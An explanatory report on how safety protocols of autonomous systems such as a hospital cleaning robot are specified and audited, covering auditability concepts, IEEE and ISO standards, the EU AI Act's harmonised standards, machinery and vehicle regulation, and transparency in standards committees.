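# Making and Auditing the Safety Protocols of Autonomous Systems Under Technical Standards and Law

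## What makes a safety protocol auditable

An autonomous system makes its own decisions in response to its inputs, with varying human involvement. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and programs that read scans and suggest diagnoses. Because these systems can hurt people, their makers give them safety protocols, which are defined behaviours or procedures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as stopping when a person comes too close. A protocol is auditable if an independent person can check, from preserved evidence, whether the maker specified, built and tested it properly and whether the system then followed it.

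Standards bodies and regulators increasingly expect makers to supply that evidence. For instance, *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for artificial intelligence (AI) requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", so that an inspector can trace decisions through the whole life of a system. The practice is still young, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that AI auditors mostly lack the settled tools, measures and training that financial auditors have.

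Hospitals already use cleaning robots. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) lists several, including the Swingobot 2000, which cleans floors autonomously, and the UVD robot, which disinfects with ultraviolet light. A fictional example is a similar robot that scrubs hospital corridors while patients, visitors and porters are using them. It has sensors, brakes, and software that detects whether a person is ahead. Its main safety protocol is that it must stop for people. An auditor would ask whether this covers a patient in a wheelchair or a child sitting on the floor, how close the robot may come before it stops, and what it should do if a sensor fails.

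### Auditability and its neighbours

Writers on AI often conflate auditability with transparency and explainability. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) gives working definitions from a draft standard on transparency. It defines transparency as the honest transfer of information about the causes of an action or decision, from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, in a form the stakeholder can understand. Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. If a visitor asks a cleaning robot why it has stopped and it replies that someone is in its way, the robot is explainable to the visitor, but the reply is not evidence that it stops every time it should.

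A system is auditable if it can be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards, and Verma and colleagues hold that it need not be inherently transparent or explainable. If the robot's person detector were a neural network that nobody could interpret, an auditor could still compare the written requirement with the test results and the logs. But Verma and colleagues also count opaque models among the main technical obstacles to auditing. An auditor might learn from the logs that the detector missed a patient in a white gown, but not why, and nobody could then predict which other people it would miss.

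Definitions also differ on what auditability is a property of. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the system and the organisation behind it. *AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for continuous auditing, instead defines it as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate, relevant material that answers concrete questions. Under this definition, the same robot can be auditable for a certifier with full access to the maker's archive but not for the hospital that bought it. This definition is more practical because anyone applying it must specify the auditor and the question.

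Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Winfield and colleagues use "verification" for the question "is this system right?" and "validation" for the question "is this the right system?" Engineers verify the cleaning robot by checking whether it stops at the distance in its specification, and validate it by checking whether that distance is adequate on a real ward, where a confused patient may step out of a doorway. The maker normally does both jobs, and an auditor examines the record of them.

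A protocol can be auditable without being safe. If a maker chooses a stopping distance that is far too short, builds and tests the robot to that figure, and logs every collision, an auditor could reconstruct everything that happened, but the robot would still hit people. Conversely, a careful engineer who keeps no notes may build a robot that never hits anyone, but no outsider could establish that it won't. The separate term "assessment" therefore refers to a technical judgement on whether the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe. An audit checks evidence against stated criteria, so it will catch the short stopping distance only if one of the criteria concerns how the maker chose it.

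### What an audit needs

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are met. The guidelines concern the way organisations run themselves, but ISO allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the particular competence required. They also include a good test of whether auditing works, which is that auditors "working independently from one another" should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

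Auditors need a clear criterion, meaning a requirement to compare the evidence with, if they are to reach the same conclusion. "The robot shall operate safely around people" is too vague, because two honest auditors could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it complies. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires criteria to be public and to let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. ISO is less strict and accepts an organisation's own policies as criteria, alongside laws and published standards. A maker can therefore truthfully announce that its robot passed an audit when the only criterion was a rule the maker wrote itself. Publishing the criteria at least lets readers of the audit report see this.

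Auditors need evidence that has been recorded and kept. Verma and colleagues report that the AI industry tends to treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, and they list incomplete documents and weak logging among the main organisational obstacles to an audit. Evidence that is kept can still lack detail. IEEE, a worldwide professional organisation of engineers that also publishes standards, reports in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* that driverless cars have carried simple event recorders whose data showed investigators what went wrong but not why. The cleaning robot would have the same problem if its log recorded each use of the brakes but not what the sensors had detected. After a collision, an auditor could see that the robot had not braked, but not whether it had missed the person or had detected the person and failed to act.

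In many of those driverless-car cases, the companies shared the data voluntarily, so they could presumably have declined. An auditor with no right of access sees only what the maker chooses to show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means putting inputs into a system and observing the outputs without seeing the inner workings. The paper argues that this minimum balances protecting trade secrets and private data with keeping audits standard and efficient. An auditor with black-box access to the cleaning robot could step in front of it many times, in many ways, and note whether it stops. This tests how the robot behaves today, but it doesn't show how the robot behaved on the ward last month or whether the maker ever thought about people on crutches. Auditing the whole protocol also requires the logs and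 design documents, and the paper offers a way to decide how much access to grant beyond the minimum.

An audit also depends on the auditor's competence and independence. ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and lets an audit team bring in a technical expert who advises without acting as an auditor. An auditor who knows quality paperwork but nothing about sensors might accept a file of braking tests without noticing that every test used a standing adult in dark clothes. The engineer who wrote the braking software would notice at once, but is also the person least likely to look for what the tests missed. For this reason, ISO makes independence one of its seven principles of auditing. The 2018 edition of its auditing guidelines acknowledged that internal auditors in a small organisation may not be fully independent of the work they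 check, and called for every effort to remove bias.

An audit also needs a consequence, which the definitions do not guarantee. ISO's definition stops at the evaluation of evidence, and the guidelines deal with follow-up separately. *AI auditing* (2024) includes the aim of accountability in its definition, so an independent assessment is an audit only if it is meant, explicitly or implicitly, to help inform consequential judgements about the technology. Suppose an auditor records that the cleaning robot does not stop for wheelchairs, but the hospital files the report and uses the robot unchanged the next morning. This would be an audit by ISO's definition, and by the stricter one too if accountability was the aim, but people in wheelchairs would be no safer. For the audit to improve the safety protocol, somebody must have the duty or the power to act on the finding, if only by keeping the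 robot off the wards until the maker has repaired it.

### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do it. A customer or another interested party conducts a second-party audit; the hospital, for example, might inspect the robot maker's test records before buying. Independent bodies, such as certification companies and government agencies, conduct third-party audits. Some of these end in a certificate, which *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) describes as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements.

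Internal auditors have the easiest access, and they can work while the design can still be changed. Outsiders seldom trust them, which Verma and colleagues attribute partly to differences in how companies run internal audits and partly to how rarely companies release the results. Internal audits are still useful to outsiders because they leave records. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes a comment from the company Holistic AI that internal assessments produce the logs, databases and registers that external auditors later depend on.

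External auditors are independent of a system's maker, but Verma and colleagues warn that if they first examine the system after its release, remedies can take a long time and harm can spread in the meantime. External auditors don't need official status. The newsroom ProPublica audited COMPAS, an algorithm that the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and found systemic racial bias against defendants of colour. Such outsiders usually lack the power to demand the maker's files. A hospital can write that power into its purchase contract for the cleaning robot, which gives second-party auditors leverage over the maker.

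### What a technical standard is

Auditors take many of their criteria from technical standards. Winfield and Studley quote BS 0, the British standard for writing standards, which defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized ...", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Winfield's *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* cites ISO's total of 22,482 standards, including separate ones for manual and electric toothbrushes.

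Volunteer experts do most of the drafting of standards. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and any member body interested in a subject has the right to a place on its technical committee. IEEE runs its own working groups. Both organisations formally review and approve drafts before publication, and Winfield and Studley see this rigour as the main difference between a standard and a benchmark, which is a shared test that a research community draws up for itself. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

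An auditor can check conformity to some types of standard but not others. Winfield and Studley list five types: specifications, test methods, practices, guidelines, and definitions of terms. An organisation or a product can conform to a specification, a test method or a practice, but it cannot fail a guideline, because guidelines set no requirements. ISO 13482, on personal care robots, sets safety requirements, so an auditor can record an unmet requirement as a nonconformity. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, describes 20 ethical hazards and advises designers on reducing them, but a designer who ignores the advice has broken no requirement. ISO's auditing guidelines are also guidance; the requirements for bodies that audit and certify management systems are in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

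Standards that do set requirements can be process standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality management, which govern how an organisation works, or performance standards, which fix what the product must achieve and leave the method open. For the cleaning robot, a process requirement might oblige the maker to list foreseeable hazards and revise the list after every incident, while a performance requirement might be that the robot stops before it touches anyone. An auditor who checks only one kind of requirement will miss failures of the other kind. A maker can satisfy the process requirement and still ship a robot that bumps into patients, and a robot can pass every braking test even though its maker has no procedure for noticing when a software update has impaired the braking.

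### From ethical principles to the IEEE 7000 series

The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* sets out eight general principles. One is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". IEEE announced the initiative behind the document, later renamed the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, on 5 April 2016. IEEE says that more than 100 experts wrote the first version, published that December, and that the public sent back over two hundred pages of comments.

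An auditor could not use that sentence as it stands, because it does not specify who should be able to discover the basis, or from what. The initiative's committees also had the task of proposing standards. *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends a standard with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", which led to IEEE 7001, published in 2021. By the time of Winfield's article, 14 working groups were drafting standards numbered from P7000 upwards (the P marks a project still in draft), on matters from data privacy to fail-safe design. Winfield, who chaired the P7001 group and so was hardly a neutral witness, called the initiative a watershed. Some drafts did become standards, and Winfield and Studley counted six in print by 2023. In January of that year IEEE began to offer selected standards on AI ethics and governance free of charge (IEEE, 2023), which helps anyone who wants to know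 what criteria an auditor has used.

Safety engineers had been doing related work for much longer. They had standards for industrial robots, flight recorders for air accident investigators, and the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Winfield regards the older safety standards as implicit ethical standards, since they rest on the principle that products should do no harm. The newer movement borrowed openly from safety engineering. *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends that robots store sensor and internal data securely for accident investigators, as an aircraft's black box does. Another of its principles, which safety engineers would have found familiar, is that makers and operators should provide evidence of effectiveness and fitness for purpose.

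The two traditions meet most clearly in IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design. It began as one of the initiative's ethics projects, but the committee responsible for it belongs to IEEE's Reliability Society, which studies how and why equipment fails. IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and published the standard in July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) names three sources of failure in autonomous systems: wear in the components, stress from the surroundings, and the system's own inadequate model of its environment. Engineers have handled the first for generations, and a worn brake on the cleaning robot is an example. A hardware inspection would not reveal the third, such as the robot's failure to recognise a patient lying on the floor as a person. IEEE has since authorised a further project, P7009.1, on how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves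 anomalously (IEEE, 2024).

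## Finding out which standards and laws apply

A maker has to know which standards and laws apply to its system before it can collect evidence of compliance, and the auditor needs the same list. Laws bind anyone within their scope. Most technical standards are voluntary, so a maker that finds a relevant one still has to work out the consequences of not following it.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

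A legislature can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a law. In 2008, the US Congress did this with ASTM F963, a toy safety standard that had been voluntary. Companies may no longer sell toys in the US that fail it.

EU law is usually less direct. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard, called a harmonised standard, to support a particular law. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must presume that it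 meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

A maker may show compliance without following a harmonised standard, but it must then persuade the authorities that its own method is good enough. The presumption of conformity that comes with following a standard doesn't protect a dangerous product. Under Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, an authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system endangers health or safety must still require the company responsible to remove the risk.

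Many countries use type approval for road vehicles. A manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle until a public authority has examined a sample vehicle and approved the design. To be approved, the design must meet the technical requirements in the approval rules, which sometimes also cite standards.

Private parties can also make a standard binding. The hospital that buys the cleaning robot could require in the contract that it conform to IEC 63327, an international standard for commercial automatic floor-cleaning machines, or reach a certain level of transparency under IEEE 7001. If the robot fell short, the hospital could claim for breach of contract even if no law mentioned either standard. Insurers have long used similar leverage by refusing cover or charging more for products that don't meet a standard. The organisation that publishes UL 4600, a standard on safety cases for autonomous products,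 grew out of a testing laboratory that fire insurers backed in Chicago in 1894.

In court, a standard can be evidence of what a careful maker would have done, but it is rarely conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a robot maker could meet every industry standard and still be negligent if the standards did not cover patients lying on the floor.

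Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The same presumption applies if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to. The maker can try to rebut the presumption, but a company that withholds its test records could lose the case for that reason alone.

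### The AI Act's rules on standards and assessment

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on the makers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because another EU safety law already regulates it as a product, or regulates a product that it helps to keep safe. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets technical requirements on matters such as risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 sets out the duties of the provider, usually the maker, including the duty to run a quality management system (Article 17).

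Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. To use this presumption, a provider first checks whether the Official Journal cites the standard for the AI Act, because a standard has no legal effect under the Act without that citation. The provider then checks the standard's Z annex, which matches its clauses to provisions of the law. The presumption covers only those provisions, and the provider must show compliance with any other requirements by other means.

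So far the Official Journal cites one such standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are writing the AI Act standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation, records that they adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard chiefly supports compliance with Article 17, and that others will follow on subjects including risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Those are still drafts, marked by the prefix "pr", such as prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. A provider can prepare by following the drafts, but they give no presumption of conformity.

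For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity only for the technical requirements of Section 2, but quality management (Article 17) is in Section 3. In its reply, the European Commission nevertheless treats Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard can give the presumption, and a 2026 amendment to Article 40 refers to both sections.

Providers cannot rely on a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard on AI management systems, to meet Article 17. Some companies already hold this certificate. The Commission considered using the standard to support Article 17 but decided against it because it found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in how they define risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

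Delays in preparing the standards also contributed to a delay in the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start only once support tools, including harmonised standards, were available, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose official text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among its reasons. The regulation entered into force on 27 July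 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 43 determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most Annex III uses, the provider alone checks the system. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are rules the Commission can write when standards are missing or inadequate. Otherwise a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments, must examine the quality management system and the technical documents. Only the quality management standard has been cited,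 so a biometrics company would have to use a notified body if the rules applied today.

The 2026 regulation rewrote the procedure for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which include those on medical devices, lifts and toys. To show that a product meets its legal requirements, the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the product's own law. That assessment also covers the AI Act's technical requirements and the quality management system. Notified bodies that already work under the product law can carry out the assessment if they meet certain conditions of the AI Act, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

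Some of these product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may now use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the technical requirements of the AI Act. Nobody can meet this condition yet, because the necessary standards are still drafts and the Commission wrote in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications. The amended article adds that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party procedure merely because its product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component. The two provisions are difficult to read together, so a manufacturer that wants to assess its own product would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the second.

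### Road vehicles, machinery and the cleaning robot

Section B of Annex I lists the laws on road vehicles, aviation, railways and marine equipment. The AI Act mostly leaves the products covered by these laws to the laws themselves, and Articles 40 and 43 do not apply to them. When the Commission writes detailed rules under the vehicle laws, it must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account. The maker of a driverless car will therefore find its AI duties in the type-approval rules for vehicles, as the Commission updates them. "Take into account" is a weak instruction, so how much of the AI Act ends up in the rules for cars will depend on what the Commission writes.

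The cleaning robot is machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved from Section A to Section B. Its maker should therefore start with the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. That regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and already contains safety requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. The robot only cleans floors, so where it works does not make it a medical device.

The maker then has to find out whether the robot's AI is high-risk. It is high-risk if it is a safety component or a regulated product in itself, and if the product needs a third-party assessment under its own law. The software that detects people meets the first condition because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Software that only plans an efficient cleaning route would not, because the 2026 regulation excludes AI used solely for convenience or performance. But the route planner would count as a safety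 component if a fault in it could send the robot down a staircase.

Whether the robot meets the second condition is less certain. The Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of such systems when they are built into a machine. A person detector that kept learning in the hospital would clearly fall under this rule. If the maker trained the detector once and froze it before sale, it is debatable whether the rule applies, and the maker should settle the point with a notified body before the design is final. The robot's Wi-Fi doesn't affect the answer, because the 2026 regulation disregards third-party assessments required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

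If the detector is high-risk, the AI Act's technical requirements will apply to it through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These must ensure that the AI Act's technical requirements "are reflected", which is stronger wording than for cars, along with its rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must also keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Compliance is now simpler for the robot maker because it has only one regulation to satisfy, but it cannot yet read the requirements that its detector will have to meet.

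The move also brought a temporary rule linking the two laws. Until the Official Journal cites machinery standards for high-risk AI, or the Commission adopts common specifications for it, a machine's high-risk AI that complies with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act will be presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. EN 18286 can therefore be useful to the robot maker, even though Article 40 doesn't apply to the robot. It would help with quality management, but not with showing that the robot stops in time. For that, the maker needs the ordinary machinery standards, such as ISO 13849 on the safety-related parts of control systems, and has to check which of them the Official Journal cites for the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must also request standards that serve both the AI Act and the product laws, so makers could eventually have one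 set to follow instead of two.

Suppose the maker plans to sell its first robots in spring 2027. It would need to comply with the Machinery Regulation as it stands, laws on radio equipment and, if the cameras record identifiable patients, data protection law. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would not yet apply, but the maker would still benefit from keeping the design records and test results it will need to meet them, because in 2028 it won't be able to recover decisions that nobody recorded in 2026.

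### Automated driving

Governments have harmonised much of vehicle regulation through the United Nations since the 1950s. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It adopted two sets because its members belong to different treaties. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, and both sets of rules rely on a safety case from its manufacturer.

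UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose parties include the EU, the UK, Japan and Australia. When one party's authority grants type approval to a system under a UN Regulation, the other parties that apply that Regulation must accept the approval, and the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the examination in each country. Parties have six months after notification to object to a new Regulation, so No. 185 can take effect around the beginning of 2027 at the earliest. A country that accepts an approval still determines through its traffic law where driverless cars may drive and who is liable for an offence.

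Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which countries without type approval can also join. The United States, Canada and China are parties. A global technical regulation contains technical requirements but no approval procedure. A country that votes for one must start the process of making it national law but doesn't have to complete it. Manufacturers have no duty under the regulation until a country makes it law.

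In the United States, manufacturers certify that each of their vehicles meets the federal safety standards issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but it can buy and test them, investigate defects and order recalls. For an auditor, self-certification differs from type approval mainly in when officials see the manufacturer's evidence. A type-approval authority sees it before the vehicle reaches the public, but under self-certification an official may first ask for it after a crash. Self-certification lets manufacturers introduce new designs faster, and the threat of a recall gives them an incentive to get those designs right. But it works best where a standard specifies a repeatable test, such as one for braking distance. It is harder to apply to a driving system's decisions, because the system will encounter situations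 on the road that don't occur on any test track.

The US is still developing its rules on automated driving. NHTSA has an open docket (a public file for comments) on guidance for these systems. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would do. A proposed federal law would require safety cases for self-driving trucks. Until Congress passes it, a truck developer that writes a safety case to UL 4600 does so by choice, or because a customer or insurer insists.

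Great Britain has added another approval on top of type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a company must then take responsibility for how it drives. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The public can easily understand this standard, but an auditor would need more detailed criteria to apply it. The scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027.

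### Frontier AI developers

Product-safety laws written for machines or vehicles don't cover autonomous systems that consist only of software. However, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models are beginning to face audit duties. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. At the federal level, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January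 2027, so the companies are due to hire auditors before the audit criteria are settled.

### Closed committees and paywalled standards

Private organisations write harmonised standards, even though these standards have legal effects. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring transparency, openness and accountability in how the AI Act standards were being developed. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It asked for meeting minutes and experts' affiliations to be published, and for consultants to disclose their clients.

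The complaint matters more because the committees' decisions are not only technical. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, published in September 2025, pointed out that they would also face "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk AI so as to protect fundamental rights. Suppose a standard accepted a person detector that missed one person in 100,000 (an invented figure). Engineers could measure whether a detector achieved this, but the committee would have to make a value judgment about whether hospital patients should bear that risk in exchange for cleaner floors, and whether the rate may be higher for people in wheelchairs.

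The paywall part of the objection has become weaker. National standards bodies sell European standards, and for a long time anyone who wanted to read one had to pay. In *Public.Resource.Org* (5 March 2024), a case about access to harmonised standards on toy safety, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards. Since the Official Journal now cites EN 18286, a patients' group could ask the Commission for a copy. The ruling doesn't help with a standard that matters only because a contract or an insurer requires it, which might be true of IEC 63327 in the robot's case. A patient might still have to buy that standard to find out what the hospital had demanded.

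In its reply, the Commission argued that the ruling does not cover access to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effects until the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that it must refuse to disclose preparatory material because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The argument about legal effects is sound as far as it goes, but it means that citizens gain a right to read a standard only when they can no longer influence it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not convinced that the Court had settled the question. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

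Outsiders also can't easily check who writes the standards. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This is some evidence against the charge of industry dominance, but the independents might be consultants with industry clients, and a headcount doesn't show who drafts the text. The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

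Groups representing the public do take part in writing standards. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year, and gives ETUC €366,000, for all their work on standards. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group that drafted that standard. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the procedures. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford.

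Anyone can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, a consultation held before adoption. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the late AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if an enquiry's outcome is positive, they can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a gap in the protection of patients that someone had pointed out during the enquiry. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the change could undermine consensus.

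The strongest defence of the system is that public bodies control the beginning and end of the process. The Commission writes the request for a standard and decides whether to cite the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with, among other things, the level of detail in the technical requirements. Their checklist includes whether a standard avoids leaving room for arbitrary choices and has reproducible tests, both of which an auditor also needs. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference. But the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements, so the committee chooses the error rate when the law allows more than one.

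The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, as reported in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman credited the Commission with holding the standards bodies accountable, reviewing the substance of their work and trying to involve civil society. But the Ombudsman also stressed that procedures that shape how EU law is applied should be transparent, and made a series of suggestions. These were announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can decline them, because the Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders.

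On this evidence, the critics are right that the process is closed, but they have not proved that industry controls the outcome. Publishing the minutes and affiliations would be an easy way to find out whether it does. It would also help auditors, who can read a threshold in a harmonised standard but, without the minutes, usually cannot learn which alternatives the committee rejected or whether anyone asked about people in wheelchairs.

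## Turning a hazard into a requirement that can be checked

A requirement such as "The robot stops safely near people" is too vague to audit because it gives no distance, speed or floor surface. To write a checkable requirement, the maker identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, chooses a behaviour that protects people, states it with a threshold, and links it to a test and a responsible person. Several standards cover parts of this work, and they differ in what they require the maker to document.

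### Identifying the hazards

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Most obviously, the robot could hit someone, but it could also trap a foot against a wall, leave a puddle that a patient slips on, or block the corridor during an emergency. The designer should record who could be hurt as well as what could happen, since a nudge that a porter would barely notice could knock over a patient with a walking frame.

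Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. It covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken brake or a crashed computer. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) also lists ISO 26262, which adapts the approach to road vehicles, and ISO 13849, for machinery. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, quotes a related standard that defines a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". A requirement for an emergency stop must therefore name the event that the stop prevents.

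A robot can also hurt someone while every part works as specified. The camera might fail to distinguish a white gown from a white wall, or the wheels might slide on a wet floor. ISO 21448 deals with such cases in road vehicles. It requires designers to list the triggering conditions that expose a weakness in the design, along with foreseeable misuse. Misuse of the robot might include a visitor letting a child ride on it. The standard doesn't apply to cleaning robots, but their makers can use the same method.

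ISO 21448 also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. An auditor can check that the maker dealt with each known scenario, but can only judge how thoroughly the maker searched for unknown ones. For example, the auditor can ask how many hours engineers spent watching real wards and whether they were still finding new problems when they stopped.

BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design, widens the list further. The current edition, published by the British standards body BSI (2023), counts psychological and social hazards as ethical hazards, and treats physical hazards as implying ethical ones. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* explains that most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress. A robot that always stops a hand's breadth from a patient's shins has injured nobody, but the patient may be afraid to walk to the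 bathroom. The previous edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), had separate clauses on ethical risk assessment and on verification and validation, so a designer who follows the guide should record both the measure taken against fear and how to check that it works.

### Estimating the risk

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where one group scored several systems, including a firefighting drone and a factory robot, from 0 to 5 on risk and nine other characteristics. Every system scored 4 or 5 for risk. The group called its scores subjective, and an auditor could do little with them alone. The designer needs to record the reasoning behind a score so that someone else can dispute it.

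Functional-safety standards turn that reasoning into an integrity level, which determines how reliable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 has four automotive levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, which depend on the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether the driver or others could control it. The designer writes a safety goal for each hazardous event and assigns the goal a level. More detailed requirements then specify the safe state and how quickly the vehicle must reach it after a fault.

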